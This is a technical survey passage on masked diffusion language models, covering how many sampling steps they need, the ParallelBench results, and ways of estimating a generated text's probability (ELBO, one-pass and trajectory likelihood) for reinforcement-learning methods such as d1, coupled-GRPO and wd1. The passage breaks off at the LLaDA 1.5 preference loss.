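*Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of steps a masked diffusion model needs depends on how error is measured. The token error rate is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average number of bits per token the model needs to encode true texts. The sequence error rate is the probability that the model writes a text that the true language does not allow.

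The positive result concerns n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. With a suitable schedule, on the order of (n − 1)/εⁿ steps bring the token error rate close to the best possible, where ε sets how close. The number of steps needed does not grow with the length of the text.

The negative result concerns hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from one position to the next and determines which tokens are likely. Feng and colleagues showed that for one language generated by such a model, with a vocabulary of only 16 tokens, more than half of the generated texts contain an error when the number of steps is a certain constant times the length. The number of steps therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the length, which removes the advantage over autoregressive decoding.

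The two results are compatible because perplexity averages over tokens. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens might contain ten city names, each equally likely to be New York or Los Angeles. If the sampler fills in both words of each name in a single step and does everything else perfectly, the ten names add 10 bits in total, or 0.01 bits per token, which raises perplexity by 0.7%. But only one text in 1,024 has all ten names right. In a text twice as long with twice as many names, perplexity rises by the same 0.7%, but only about one text in a million has every name right.

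The theorems assume that the network's error is below a fixed limit for every position in every partly masked text. The sampler picks positions at random and never revises them, so the proof does not cover confidence-based samplers or remasking. The negative result also concerns one specially built language.

In experiments on artificial languages, with texts of up to 512 tokens, Feng and colleagues found that a diffusion model matched an autoregressive model's perplexity in about 64 steps. Even with 2,048 steps, the diffusion model still wrote some invalid texts, while the autoregressive model wrote none. Tokens can still share a step when the schedule is random. If 512 positions are assigned uniformly at random to 2,048 steps, about 64 pairs coincide. On web text, a small masked model matched GPT-2 Medium's perplexity in 32 steps for 1,024 tokens, but on GSM8K, a larger one's accuracy fell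 sharply when it used fewer steps than tokens. The web-text result may overstate the diffusion model's quality, because another language model scored the samples. Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Single Tokens* that such scores can favour ungrammatical text full of repeated words.

Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, replied with a sharper bound that holds for any distribution of texts. If the sampler takes T steps of roughly equal size,

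KL divergence ≤ (constant / T) · (sum over tokens of the information that the rest of the text gives about that token) + training error

They point out that the earlier bound on token error becomes useless when n is large, because it requires more steps than there are tokens. They do not cover sequence error, but their formula shows the same contrast. The sum has one term per token, so it usually grows with the length of the text. Dividing it by the length gives an error per token that depends only on T, but keeping the whole text's error constant requires T to grow with the length.

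A sampler that chooses positions well can sometimes do much better. In *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling*, Wen, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked how few steps any deterministic sampler needs if the network is perfect. If each token depends directly on only the three before it, the sampler can start by writing three neighbouring tokens in the middle of the text, one at a time. The two halves are then independent of each other, so it can repeat the process on both in parallel. By their formula, a 512-token text takes at most 27 steps this way, with no error. For a random ordering of n items, however, even the best sampler needs about 0.75n steps to keep the error within half a bit.

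The negative theorem therefore applies to certain languages and samplers, not to all text. *Optimal Inference Schedules for Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found settings where the number of steps needs to grow only logarithmically with sequence length. Nobody knows the exact dependencies of ordinary language, so a real sampler can only estimate which tokens are safe to fill together. In tests by Wen and colleagues on two trained models, filling widely spaced positions first gave real text a higher average log-likelihood in five steps than random selection did in eight.

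### ParallelBench

The benchmark by Kang and colleagues contains 17 tasks designed to be easy for people. In ten, the model manages a waiting line of customers, for example by reversing it, shuffling it or replacing someone. Five are short writing tasks, and two are puzzles. When a prompt allows only one correct answer, the prompt determines every token and the total correlation is zero. The model has to choose tokens that are consistent with each other when a prompt has many correct answers.

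Shuffling four names, each one token long, shows the difficulty. A network with perfect token predictions always succeeds if it fills one position at a time. If it fills two positions per step, sampling each independently, it picks different names with probability 3/4 in the first step and 1/2 in the second, so it succeeds 37.5% of the time. If it fills all four at once, it succeeds 9.4% of the time.

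Kang and colleagues tested LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, on lines of three to six people. When it filled one token per step, the model was almost perfect at replacing a random person but less than 50% accurate at replacing the person at a stated position. As it filled more tokens per step, its accuracy fell quickly on the random version but held steady on the stated-position version. After further training on each task, accuracy on the stated-position version rose to nearly 100%, even with parallel decoding, but accuracy on random replacement and shuffling still fell as the model filled more tokens at once. The extra training corrected poor predictions but not the errors caused by choosing tokens independently, which is the clearest evidence for separating the two kinds of error.

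The mistakes look like the two-city example. When asked to shuffle a line that included Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez, the model returned "Jessica Lopez" and "Tyler Martin". It also wrote "drinks drinks" in a summary and "an disrespectful student" in a paraphrase.

The next table compares models on harder versions of the waiting-line tasks, with 15 people in line. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of grammatical sentences. LLaDA 1.5 and Dream filled two tokens per step, and Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, used its own settings. The last two columns show autoregressive models.

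| Task | Dependence between tokens | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream 7B | Mercury | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the line | None | 99 | 91 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Shuffle the line | Very high | 18 | 87 | 92 | 85 | 96 |
| Solve a 4×4 Sudoku | None | 30.6 | 95.4 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Write a 4×4 Latin square | Very high | 35.3 | 34.7 | 59 | 88 | 24 |
| Join four unrelated words in a sentence | Very high | 72 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

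These comparisons mix the effect of parallel decoding with other differences between the models. Dream and Qwen2.5 7B are the closest pair, because Dream started from Qwen's weights. Dream is much worse at Latin squares (grids with no repeated symbol in any row or column) and at sentences, but slightly better at shuffling and far better at Sudoku. The shuffling result doesn't fit the theory, but the puzzle results do, because a Sudoku has one solution and a Latin square has many.

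ParallelBench includes tasks chosen for strong dependence between tokens. LLaDA 1.5 lost only a little accuracy on GSM8K and other standard benchmarks as it filled more tokens per step.

### Partly finished texts that training did not cover

The theorem of Feng and colleagues assumes good predictions for every partly masked text, but the training loss only measures how good predictions are on average over random masks. The masks a sampler produces are not random in this way. Suppose a 20-token answer is half finished. Random masking of ten tokens would leave exactly the last ten masked once in 184,756 tries on average, while a sampler that works from left to right produces that mask every time. A confidence-based sampler produces other patterns, for example by filling in punctuation or end-of-text tokens early.

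Most training therefore uses mask patterns that rarely occur in generation. Networks can often handle patterns they have hardly seen, so their predictions may still be accurate during generation, but a low average training loss doesn't guarantee this. According to Wen and colleagues, Kim and colleagues identified this mismatch between training and generation in 2026 and proposed training with masks like those that occur in generation. The reinforcement-learning method MDPO also addresses the mismatch.

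The visible tokens also come from real text in training but from the model's own output in generation. Independent choices in one step can therefore create unfamiliar input for the next. If the model has generated "New Angeles", every later prediction depends on a place that does not exist. Uniform-noise models are trained on text with wrong tokens, but those tokens are random, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to fit their context and are harder to detect. For example, a model is more likely to write "20 km" by mistake than "violin km".

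Autoregressive models have a related weakness called exposure bias. They train on true earlier tokens but generate from their own, and Kuleshov and colleagues note that an early error can spread through the rest of the text. However, they always predict from all the earlier tokens and no later ones, so the pattern of visible positions is the same in training and generation. A diffusion model has to handle unfamiliar patterns as well as its own errors, although a suitable sampler lets it go back and correct those errors.

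It is hard to say how much this second problem matters in practice. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) notes that in language, model errors, sampler errors and evaluation noise are difficult to separate.

### More steps, error correction and distillation

Taking more steps reduces the error from choosing tokens independently. Filling one token per step eliminates that error but also loses most of the speed advantage. More steps do not reduce the training error in Li and Cai's formula. Asking the model to reason before answering also helps, because it can make choices in its reasoning before it writes the final list. When Kang and colleagues tried this, they had to allow eight times as many output tokens.

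Error correction lets the model revise a bad token. Zhou, Wu and Zanette found that remasking greatly raised accuracy on Sudoku, but Kang and colleagues found no significant improvement on waiting-line tasks from two remasking samplers, one of them ReMDM. One likely reason is that a shuffled list with a repeated name, unlike a partly erased Sudoku, does not show what the correction should be. The ReMDM test was also narrow because it revised only one token at a time. Kuleshov and colleagues describe another approach, in which the network is trained further to overwrite wrong tokens directly.

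Distillation trains a fast student model to match a slower teacher. In progressive distillation, the student learns to do two steps' work in one, and each repetition of the procedure halves the number of steps. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that this is on-policy training, because the student learns from texts it generates itself, whereas ordinary diffusion training uses corrupted versions of real texts. On-policy training reduces the mismatch between training and generation, but the student still draws tokens independently. Hoogeboom and colleagues give the example of two coins that always land the same way, a pattern such a student cannot reproduce in a single step. In practice, the method gains speed by dropping some of the possible outputs.

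D-MMD, the method Hoogeboom and colleagues propose, lets the student choose between the cities before it draws the tokens. Suppose generation starts from random tokens. The student can learn to map half of the possible starting sequences to "New York" and half to "Los Angeles". It is then almost certain about both tokens for any one start, so drawing them separately does no harm, and both cities still appear equally often across all starts. Hoogeboom and colleagues confirmed that their students' predictions became more certain in this way, and report that the students matched or outperformed their teachers with fewer steps. However, the student is still trained to match the teacher's distribution, and the training does not check whether a finished answer is correct.

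### Rewarding the finished text

Reinforcement learning scores the sampler's output. In the two-city example, a masked model has to fill both slots at once, and the reward is 1 for a real city and 0 for a mixture. If the model shifts from 50% to 90% on both "New" and "York", the share of real cities rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The training loss also rises, from 1 bit to 1.74 bits, because the model now badly underestimates "Los Angeles". Training on the reward pushes both probabilities towards 100%, where every output is a real city, while training on the loss would push them back to 50%.

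The drawback is that the model never writes "Los Angeles". This loss of variety may not matter for a maths problem with one correct answer, but a reward for correctness alone does nothing to prevent it. The reward also doesn't favour either city. At exactly 50%, the average gradient is zero, and chance differences between batches of rollouts determine which city the model learns to write.

A reward on finished text also addresses the second problem, since the rollouts pass through the mask patterns and mistakes that occur in real generation. This works only if training uses the same sampler as the finished product, with a similar number of steps. DiffusionGemma's training combines reinforcement learning with distillation of the sampler for this purpose, and *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes the aim as better answers in fewer forward passes. However, the policy gradient still needs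 the probability of each rollout, and an estimate that takes little compute may not match the probability under the sampler that wrote the text.

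## The probability of a generated text, and why it is hard to compute

The probability of a text under a diffusion language model is a sum over all the denoising trajectories that end in it. A text of two tokens, "A B", is enough to show what this involves. Suppose a masked diffusion model makes these (invented) predictions:

| Input to the network | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|
| □ □ | A on the left 0.6, B on the right 0.4 |
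| A □ | B on the right 0.5 |
| □ B | A on the left 0.9 |

A sampler that always fills the left slot first writes "A B" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. One that always fills the right slot first writes it with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the sampler picks the first slot at random with equal chance, the probability is the average, 0.33. If it fills both slots in one step, it draws the tokens independently, and the probability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

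Each of the four numbers is correct for its own sampler. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) describes a masked diffusion model as a family of distributions over texts, with one member for each way of choosing positions. The probability of a text is therefore undefined until someone specifies the sampler.

### Why the two orders disagree

A consistent model would give the same product in both orders, because the chain rule can factor the joint probability of A on the left and B on the right starting from either side. If p(A) = 0.6, p(B | A) = 0.5 and p(B) = 0.4, then p(A | B) must be (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.75. The network in the example returns 0.9. It computes each prediction from a different partly masked input, and nothing in its architecture guarantees that the predictions are consistent.

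Training pushes the probabilities that a model gives the same text under different orders closer together. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) points out that the lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the data, whatever order the model uses. A network that reached this minimum in every order would predict the true conditional probabilities, which are always consistent. But in the paper's experiments, a network trained on random orders, whose weights had to work for every order at once, learned significantly more slowly in the early stages than an identical network trained from left to right.

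In practice, the probability a model assigns to a text can depend on the order in which it fills the positions. Turok and colleagues scored 1,000 web texts with a small block-wise model that filled one token per step. Its perplexity was 21.46 from left to right, 22.04 with the most confident position first, and 22.35 when it ranked positions by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Over a text of 1,024 tokens, the difference between the first and last figures amounts to about 42 in the natural logarithm of the text's probability.

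### Counting the routes

A sampler that fills in one token per step can generate an N-token text in N! orders, or 3,628,800 for 10 tokens. If it can also fill in several tokens per step, the number of routes to a 10-token text rises to 102,247,563. The two-token text "A B" then has three routes (left first, right first, or both together).

Many of these routes pass through the same partly masked texts, so a program could run the network once on each and reuse the results. A text of 10 tokens has only 1,023 versions with at least one mask (2¹⁰ − 1), which is manageable. A text of 256 tokens has about 10⁷⁷, so nobody can compute the sum exactly for an answer of useful length. The sum is even harder to compute for samplers that erase tokens, because they can return to a position any number of times.

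### The evidence lower bound in four steps

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) replaces this sum with an average that random sampling can estimate. In statistics, "evidence" means the probability of the observed data. The derivation assumes a sampler that fills one position at a time, with every order equally likely.

First, write the probability of the text as an average over orders:

p(x) = average over orders of p(x along that order)

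For "A B" this is the average of 0.30 and 0.36, or 0.33.

Second, take logarithms. The curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so the average of some logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives the bound:

log p(x) ≥ average over orders of log p(x along that order)

In the example, the left side is ln 0.33 = −1.109. The right side, the ELBO, is the average of ln 0.30 = −1.204 and ln 0.36 = −1.022, which is −1.113. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.329, just under 0.33.

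Third, regroup the right side by what the network sees. Each order contributes one logarithm per token, and for "A B" the terms can be sorted into those with two masks and those with one:

ELBO = ½ (ln 0.6 + ln 0.4) + ½ (ln 0.5 + ln 0.9) = −1.113

Fourth, compare this with the training loss. At noise level t, both tokens are masked with probability t², only the right one with probability t(1 − t), and only the left one with the same probability. After multiplication by the weight 1/t, the average at that noise level is

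t (ln 0.6 + ln 0.4) + (1 − t)(ln 0.5 + ln 0.9)

As t runs from 0 to 1, both t and 1 − t average ½, so the result equals the expression in step three. The negative of the training loss on a text is therefore the text's average log-probability over random orders. Turok and colleagues prove this for texts of any length. They also show that the bound is exact only when every order gives the same product, as it would for a consistent model.

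The orders get equal weight because training masks every position at the same rate. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) proves that if each position has its own noise schedule, the loss is still an average over orders, but the schedules determine how likely each order is.

Researchers disagree about how large the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability is in practice. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, call it negligible for a well-trained model, while Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, call it non-negligible and warn that it can damage training. The gap depends on how much a text's log-probability varies across orders. If the log-probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, the gap is half their variance. For "A B" this is about 0.004. For a long answer whose log-probability has a standard deviation of 3 across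 orders, it would be 4.5. The perplexities that Turok and colleagues report do not settle the disagreement, because they compare the ELBO with an exact score that uses a different order, so the gap is not the only difference between the two.

### Estimating the bound from a few masked copies

Even the ELBO takes too much computation to calculate exactly, because it involves every partly masked version of the text. Developers instead estimate it by masking a few copies of the text at random, running the network once on each and averaging the results.

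With "A B" and a single copy, a common version of this procedure first decides at random whether to mask one token or both. It then multiplies each masked token's log-probability by the length of the text divided by the number of masks. There are three possible results:

| Masked | How often | Estimate of log p | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | ln 0.6 + ln 0.4 = −1.427 | 0.24 |
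| Right only | 1/4 | 2 × ln 0.5 = −1.386 | 0.25 |
| Left only | 1/4 | 2 × ln 0.9 = −0.211 | 0.81 |

The logarithms average −1.113, so the estimate of the ELBO is unbiased. The probabilities average 0.385, well above both the ELBO (0.329) and the quantity it bounds (0.33). Exponentiating a noisy number inflates it on average, because an upward error raises the result more than an equal downward error lowers it. Zhu and colleagues describe the same effect in their training loss, where passing an unbiased estimate through a curved function adds a bias that grows with the noise.

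They also prove that the variance falls in proportion to the number of masked copies, and that for a fixed number of copies it is lowest when each has its own noise level. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Rojas, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined the sources of the variance on 1,000 web texts. Most of it came from the random choice of noise level, and much less from the random choice of which tokens to mask at that level. The loss also rose smoothly with the noise level, so two or three well-chosen fixed levels gave most of the available improvement.

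Papers differ widely on how many copies are enough. Rojas and colleagues report that the LLaDA team needed up to 128 for reliable estimates, while Zhu and colleagues use 8 by default. According to Tang and colleagues, reinforcement learning still works with as few as 4.

Estimating probabilities from too few copies can lower a model's score on multiple-choice tests, where the program picks the candidate answer with the highest estimated probability. On a reading-comprehension test for law school applicants, where guessing would score 20%, Turok and colleagues found that LLaDA scored 19.0% with one copy, 43.9% with 32 and 55.4% with 128. Noise in the estimates matters more on this test than in reinforcement learning, because the test compares different texts. An importance ratio compares the same text under two versions of a model, and much of the noise cancels if both versions are given the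 same masks.

### The one-pass estimate

The approach that requires the least computation is to run the network once on a fully masked answer and multiply the probabilities the network assigns to the tokens of the finished text. For "A B" this gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms use this estimate because one run gives a probability for every token.

The estimate is exact for a sampler that fills in the whole answer in one step, but no useful model generates text that way. With any other sampler, later tokens depend on earlier ones, and the estimate ignores this. In the two-cities example, it gives "New York" a probability of 25% instead of the true 50%. Rojas and colleagues call the estimate severely biased for this reason.

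A test by Turok and colleagues suggests how large the error can be. They used a model trained on blocks of 16 tokens to score real text as if the model had filled each block in one step. Perplexity rose from 22 to 424, so the typical probability of a token fell by a factor of 19. The network still had all the earlier blocks as context in this test, whereas it has only the prompt when the one-pass estimate covers a whole answer.

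### The probability of one recorded trajectory

Trajectory likelihood avoids the sum by scoring only the route recorded during generation. It is 0.30 if the model filled the left slot first and 0.36 if it filled the right slot first. Reinforcement learning can use it in place of the sequence likelihood because averaging over many rollouts also averages over the routes.

These figures leave out the choice of position. If the sampler picks the position by coin toss, the left-first trajectory has probability ½ × 0.30 = 0.15 and the right-first one 0.18, for a total of 0.33. The formula in *d2*, by Wang, Turok and colleagues (2025), counts only the choice of tokens. With a coin toss, this omission doesn't change the importance ratio, because the ½ is the same for both versions of the model and cancels. But a confidence-based sampler chooses positions using the network's own predictions, so updating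 the weights can change the order. The updated model might always fill the right slot first. A recorded left-first trajectory would then be impossible, but the product of its token probabilities would not reflect this.

If the rule for choosing positions is deterministic, each text has only one possible route, so trajectory likelihood equals sequence likelihood. Turok and colleagues use this to score any finished text exactly, even one that the model did not write. Their method starts from a fully masked answer, runs the network and uses the sampler's rule to choose the next positions. It fills those positions with the true tokens instead of sampled ones, adds their log-probabilities to a running total and repeats until no masks are left. For "A B" and a left-first sampler, it returns ln 0.30. The method works for confidence, margin, entropy and threshold rules, with one or more tokens per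 step, but not for samplers that choose positions at random or erase filled tokens.

### Why every recorded state needs its own pass

Computing 0.6 × 0.5 takes two runs of the network, one on "□ □" to get the 0.6 and one on "A □" to get the 0.5. Running it on the finished text "A B" gives neither number, because both tokens are already visible. The run on "□ □" also gives a probability for B, but it is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because A is still masked.

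An autoregressive model avoids this problem because its causal mask prevents new tokens from changing the internal vectors at earlier positions, so a single run on the finished text reproduces the vectors from every earlier stage. In a model like LLaDA, each new token can change the vectors at every position. A run on a later stage therefore does not reproduce the vectors from an earlier one, and scoring a trajectory of T steps takes T runs.

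Wang and colleagues tested a shortcut in *d2*. They packed all the stages into one run on a sequence twice as long, with a custom attention pattern. In this pattern, masks cannot attend to each other, and a filled token can attend only to itself and to tokens filled before it. The result is exact if the model generated the text under the same restrictions, but LLaDA was not trained with them. On LLaDA's own answers to GSM8K problems, the true average log-probability per token was −0.128, or a probability of about 88%. The shortcut gave −3.051, or about 5%.

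Exact scoring is therefore slow for long texts. For a small masked model and texts of 1,024 tokens, Turok and colleagues measured 11.2 seconds per text for exact scoring with 1,024 runs, which was 1,328 times slower than the 0.0085 seconds for an ELBO estimate from a single run. For block-wise models, exact scoring was only 56 to 60 times slower, because each run covers one short block and the earlier text is in the cache. Exact scoring can take less computation than an ELBO estimate when texts are short. The multiple-choice answers averaged 18 to 29 tokens, so scoring them exactly took far fewer runs than an ELBO estimate with 128 copies. On the law school reading test, exact scoring also raised accuracy from 55.4% to 60.2%.

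Reinforcement learning mostly involves long answers. With 8 rollouts of 256 tokens per prompt and one token per step, a diffusion model needs 2,048 runs to score the rollouts, while an autoregressive model needs 8. The model that generated the rollouts computed its probabilities during generation and can save them. But the model in training has to score the rollouts again after every update, and the training software has to compute gradients through each run.

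The table compares the four quantities for an answer of N tokens that the model generates in T steps.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value for "A B" | Bias | Random error | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Probability of the text by any route, for a given sampler | 0.33 in random order, 0.30 left first | None | None | Up to 2ᴺ − 1 in random order, T with a deterministic rule |
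| ELBO | Average log-probability over random orders | 0.329 | Never above the random-order value, but can be above or below the value for another sampler | Falls as the number of masked copies grows | One per masked copy |
| One-pass estimate | Product of token probabilities given a fully masked answer | 0.24 | Ignores all dependence between the answer's tokens | None, unless the method also masks the prompt at random | 1 |
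| Trajectory likelihood | Probability of the token choices along the recorded route | 0.30 or 0.36 | None for that route, but leaves out all others | None | T |

### Rollouts come from a different sampler

The ELBO assumes that tokens are unmasked in random order, but Turok and colleagues know of no large masked model that reports its main results with random order. The rollouts used in training usually come from a confidence-based sampler instead. Ni and colleagues call this difference the sampler-learner mismatch, and it would remain even if the ELBO perfectly estimated the random-order likelihood.

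Suppose the network's top guess for the left slot is A, at 0.6, and its top guess for the right slot is B, at 0.4. A confidence-based sampler that fills one slot at a time always starts on the left, so it writes "A B" with probability 0.30. The ELBO gives 0.329, which is a lower bound on the random-order probability of 0.33 but is higher than the sampler's probability. In most of the tests by Turok and colleagues, the ELBO was lower than the sampler's probability. It was higher for one small model on one dataset, but the margin was small enough to be noise.

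The mismatch also affects the importance ratio, which training uses to measure how much an update changes the probability of a text. Suppose an update raises p(A | B) from 0.9 to 1.0. The sampler never uses that prediction, because it never fills the right slot first, so its probability of writing "A B" stays at 0.30 and the true ratio is 1. The ELBO still rises to 0.346, which gives a ratio of 1.05 for a change that has no effect on the output. If the update instead raises p(B | A) from 0.5 to 0.6, the true ratio is 1.20, but the ELBO gives 1.10, about half the true increase.

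Filling several tokens per step widens the gap, because the ELBO leaves out the error from choosing those tokens independently. The small block-wise model had an ELBO perplexity of 23.5 with every sampler. Its exact perplexity was between 32 and 45 when it filled two tokens per step, depending on the rule for choosing positions, and between 141 and 240 when it filled eight.

Tang and colleagues argue that the mismatch undermines the importance ratio, which is supposed to correct for the difference between two known distributions. When the rollouts come from a third distribution, the correction no longer works as intended. But they also note that random masking matches how the model was pretrained. The same weights produce the predictions in every order, so an update that improves predictions on random masks will often improve the ones the sampler uses. Experiments are needed to measure how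 much harm the mismatch does.

### How small errors become large ratios

An importance ratio is the exponential of a difference between two log-probabilities:

ρ = exp(log p under the current model − log p under the model that sampled the text)

An error in the log-probability difference therefore multiplies the ratio. An error of 0.05 changes the ratio by 5%, an error of 1 multiplies it by 2.7, and an error of 3 multiplies it by 20. Clipping the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 limits the log-probability difference to between −0.22 and +0.18, so an error of 0.2 can push the ratio outside the range even when the answer's probability has not changed.

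Errors add up over a long answer when the ratio covers the whole text. In a 200-token answer, if each token adds an error of 0.01 to the log of the ratio, the total error is 2, which multiplies the ratio by 7.4. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel. The total is then typically about 0.14, which changes the ratio by roughly 15%.

Only errors in the difference matter, so a bias that is the same for both models cancels. This cancellation helps the one-pass estimate, but not reliably. For example, when p(B | A) rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the left-first sampler's true ratio is 1.20, but the one-pass ratio stays at 1 because the predictions for a fully masked text have not changed.

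Noise from random masks can be just as misleading. Suppose the weights have not changed, but the program estimates the old log-probability of "A B" with both tokens masked and the new one with only the left token masked. The estimates correspond to probabilities of 0.24 and 0.81, so the ratio is 3.4 when it should be 1. Using the same masks for both estimates makes the ratio exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues show that sharing masks reduces the variance without extra computation, provided the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. Some noise remains once the old and new models differ.

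The remaining noise raises the ratio on average. If the error in the difference is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average ratio is 1.65 times its true value. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that the variance of the difference sets an upper limit on both the bias and the variance that the estimate adds to GRPO's loss. They warn that inflated ratios can cause exploding gradients.

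Experiments have produced conflicting results about which estimate makes training more stable. *DARE* (2026) compared training runs on two models and found that methods based on the ELBO were often more fragile than d1, which uses the one-pass estimate. One ELBO-based run on maths problems collapsed late in training. Liu and colleagues, however, rate the ELBO as the more stable approach. Both papers attribute the instability to noise in the estimate. In ELBO-based methods, the direct remedy is to average over more masked copies, each of which requires another forward pass.

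## Reinforcement learning with estimated probabilities of the finished text

Most reinforcement-learning methods for diffusion language models keep the prompt, the finished text and the reward from each rollout, much as GRPO does with an autoregressive model. They discard the record of which positions the sampler filled at each step. To estimate the probability of the finished text, they mask it again and run the network on it, usually only a few times. The methods differ in how they choose the masks and in how much an error in the estimate can distort the update.

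Most of the experiments start from the version of LLaDA trained to answer questions. Besides GSM8K, they use MATH500 (500 harder maths problems), Sudoku, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target.

### d1: one pass over a masked answer

Ma and colleagues list *d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, April 2025) as the first policy-gradient method for large diffusion language models. Its algorithm, diffu-GRPO, adapts GRPO to use the one-pass estimate. For each token's probability, it uses the probability that the network gives that token when the whole answer is masked. It keeps GRPO's per-token ratio, clipping and KL penalty.

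Diffu-GRPO also masks about 15% of the prompt's tokens at random. It masks a different set for each update, so several updates from the same batch each use a slightly different prompt.

The full d1 recipe trains the model on example solutions before it applies diffu-GRPO. Taking the best result over several answer lengths, Ma and colleagues report that scores rose from 78.2% to 82.1% on GSM8K, from 36.2% to 40.2% on MATH500, from 20.7% to 42.2% on Countdown and from 11.7% to 22.1% on Sudoku. In a comparison that Tang and colleagues compiled for *GDSD*, however, diffu-GRPO lowered LLaDA's average on the code benchmark HumanEval+ from 31.7% to 29.7%.

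Such a biased estimate probably works because every denoising step uses the same weights, so an update that makes the tokens of correct answers more likely when the whole answer is masked also tends to make them more likely at later steps. But the update trains the model only on the first step. Predictions at that step cannot capture exact agreement between tokens, which code depends on heavily.

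### Coupled-GRPO: two masks that cover every token

*DiffuCoder* (2025) introduced a 7-billion-parameter coding model, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, and a training method called coupled-GRPO. For each answer, coupled-GRPO adds two partly masked copies to the fully masked one. The first copy masks a random set of tokens, and the second masks all the others. The network therefore predicts every token once with part of the answer visible, which takes three passes in total instead of one.

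In the "A B" example, the first copy might hide A and the second B. The network then gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.5, alongside the 0.6 and 0.4 from the blank page. Two independent random masks could both hide A, leaving B without a second estimate. Pairing the masks also reduces noise, because it matches an easy copy with few hidden tokens to a hard copy with many.

The developers trained the model on 21,000 difficult problems with test cases, and rewarded it for correct formatting and for the share of tests its code passed. The average of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two coding benchmarks, rose from 63.6% to 67.9%. They then changed only the estimate, to see how much the masks mattered:

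| Estimate used in training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| Fully masked answer only | 66.5 | 77.0 |
| Same number of passes, unrelated masks | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| Complementary masks | 73.2 | 78.6 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain from 72.0% to 73.2% is two more problems solved. A second run with complementary masks, which used a slightly different baseline for the advantage, fell to 70.7% on HumanEval but reached 79.6% on MBPP. The stronger evidence for pairing the masks is the reward during training, which rose steadily with complementary masks and erratically with the alternatives. Masking part of the prompt, as in d1, did not produce a stable improvement on code.

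### wd1: weights instead of ratios

Coupled-GRPO improves the estimate but still puts it into an importance ratio, where an error in the log-probability becomes a multiplying factor. Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025), in *wd1*, removed the ratio. They started from a version of the reinforcement-learning problem that rewards a high advantage and penalises distance from the old model. It has an exact solution (leaving out a second penalty, for distance from the reference model):

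best probability of answer o ∝ old probability of o · exp(ψA)

Here ψ controls how strongly the advantage A counts. Good answers become more likely by a factor that depends only on their advantage. To move the current model towards this solution, training can maximise the log-probability of answers sampled from the old model, weighting each answer by exp(ψA). This objective uses the log-probability only once and never exponentiates it.

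These weights are all positive, however, so training would make wrong answers more likely too. If every answer in a group were wrong, it would reinforce all of them equally. wd1 therefore adds a second set of weights that pushes answers down:

loss = average of { (−w⁺ + w⁻) · log p(o) }

where w⁺ is exp(ψA) divided by its sum over the group, w⁻ is exp(−ψA) divided by its own sum, and A is the reward minus the group's mean.

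In the earlier group of eight answers with two correct, a correct answer has A = 0.75. With ψ = 1, this gives w⁺ = 0.238 and w⁻ = 0.055, so the loss raises the answer's probability with a net weight of 0.183. A wrong answer has A = −0.25, which gives w⁺ = 0.087 and w⁻ = 0.148, so the loss lowers its probability with a net weight of 0.061. The net weights are in a ratio of three to one, as are the sizes of GRPO's advantages, +1.73 and −0.58. For rewards of 0 and 1, wd1's first update from a batch therefore points in much the same direction as the plain policy gradient. The match is only approximate in practice, because wd1 computes the sums over several groups together. The methods diverge when training reuses the batch, since GRPO then uses its ratios to correct and clip the update and wd1 does not.

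wd1 also needs log-probabilities from the current model alone, whereas GRPO needs them from the current, old and reference models. It keeps d1's one-pass estimate, and so its bias.

Without the preliminary training on example solutions, wd1's reported accuracy was 76.4% on Sudoku, 58.8 points above d1, and 51.2% on Countdown, 16 points above d1. The Sudoku result varies widely across settings. The 76.4% is for answers of 256 tokens, and *GDSD* reports only 22.6% for wd1 at 128 tokens. With Dream as the starting model, wd1 averaged 33.0% on Sudoku, far below diffu-GRPO's 61.7%. Removing the ratio evidently does not always make up for a poor estimate.

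An extension, wd1++, also trains on unfinished answers. At each denoising step the network predicts every missing token, producing a complete draft. wd1++ scores these drafts alongside the final text, so it has to keep the partly masked sequences that the other methods in this family discard. It reached 44.2% on MATH500 and 84.5% on GSM8K after only 20 training steps.

### Making the ELBO less noisy

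The ELBO takes more passes than the one-pass estimate, but it averages over contexts with anything from one mask to a full set. LLaDA 1.5, by Zhu and colleagues, used it for preference training. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, so there are no rollouts to generate. The loss, known as Direct Preference Optimization, is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer ] )

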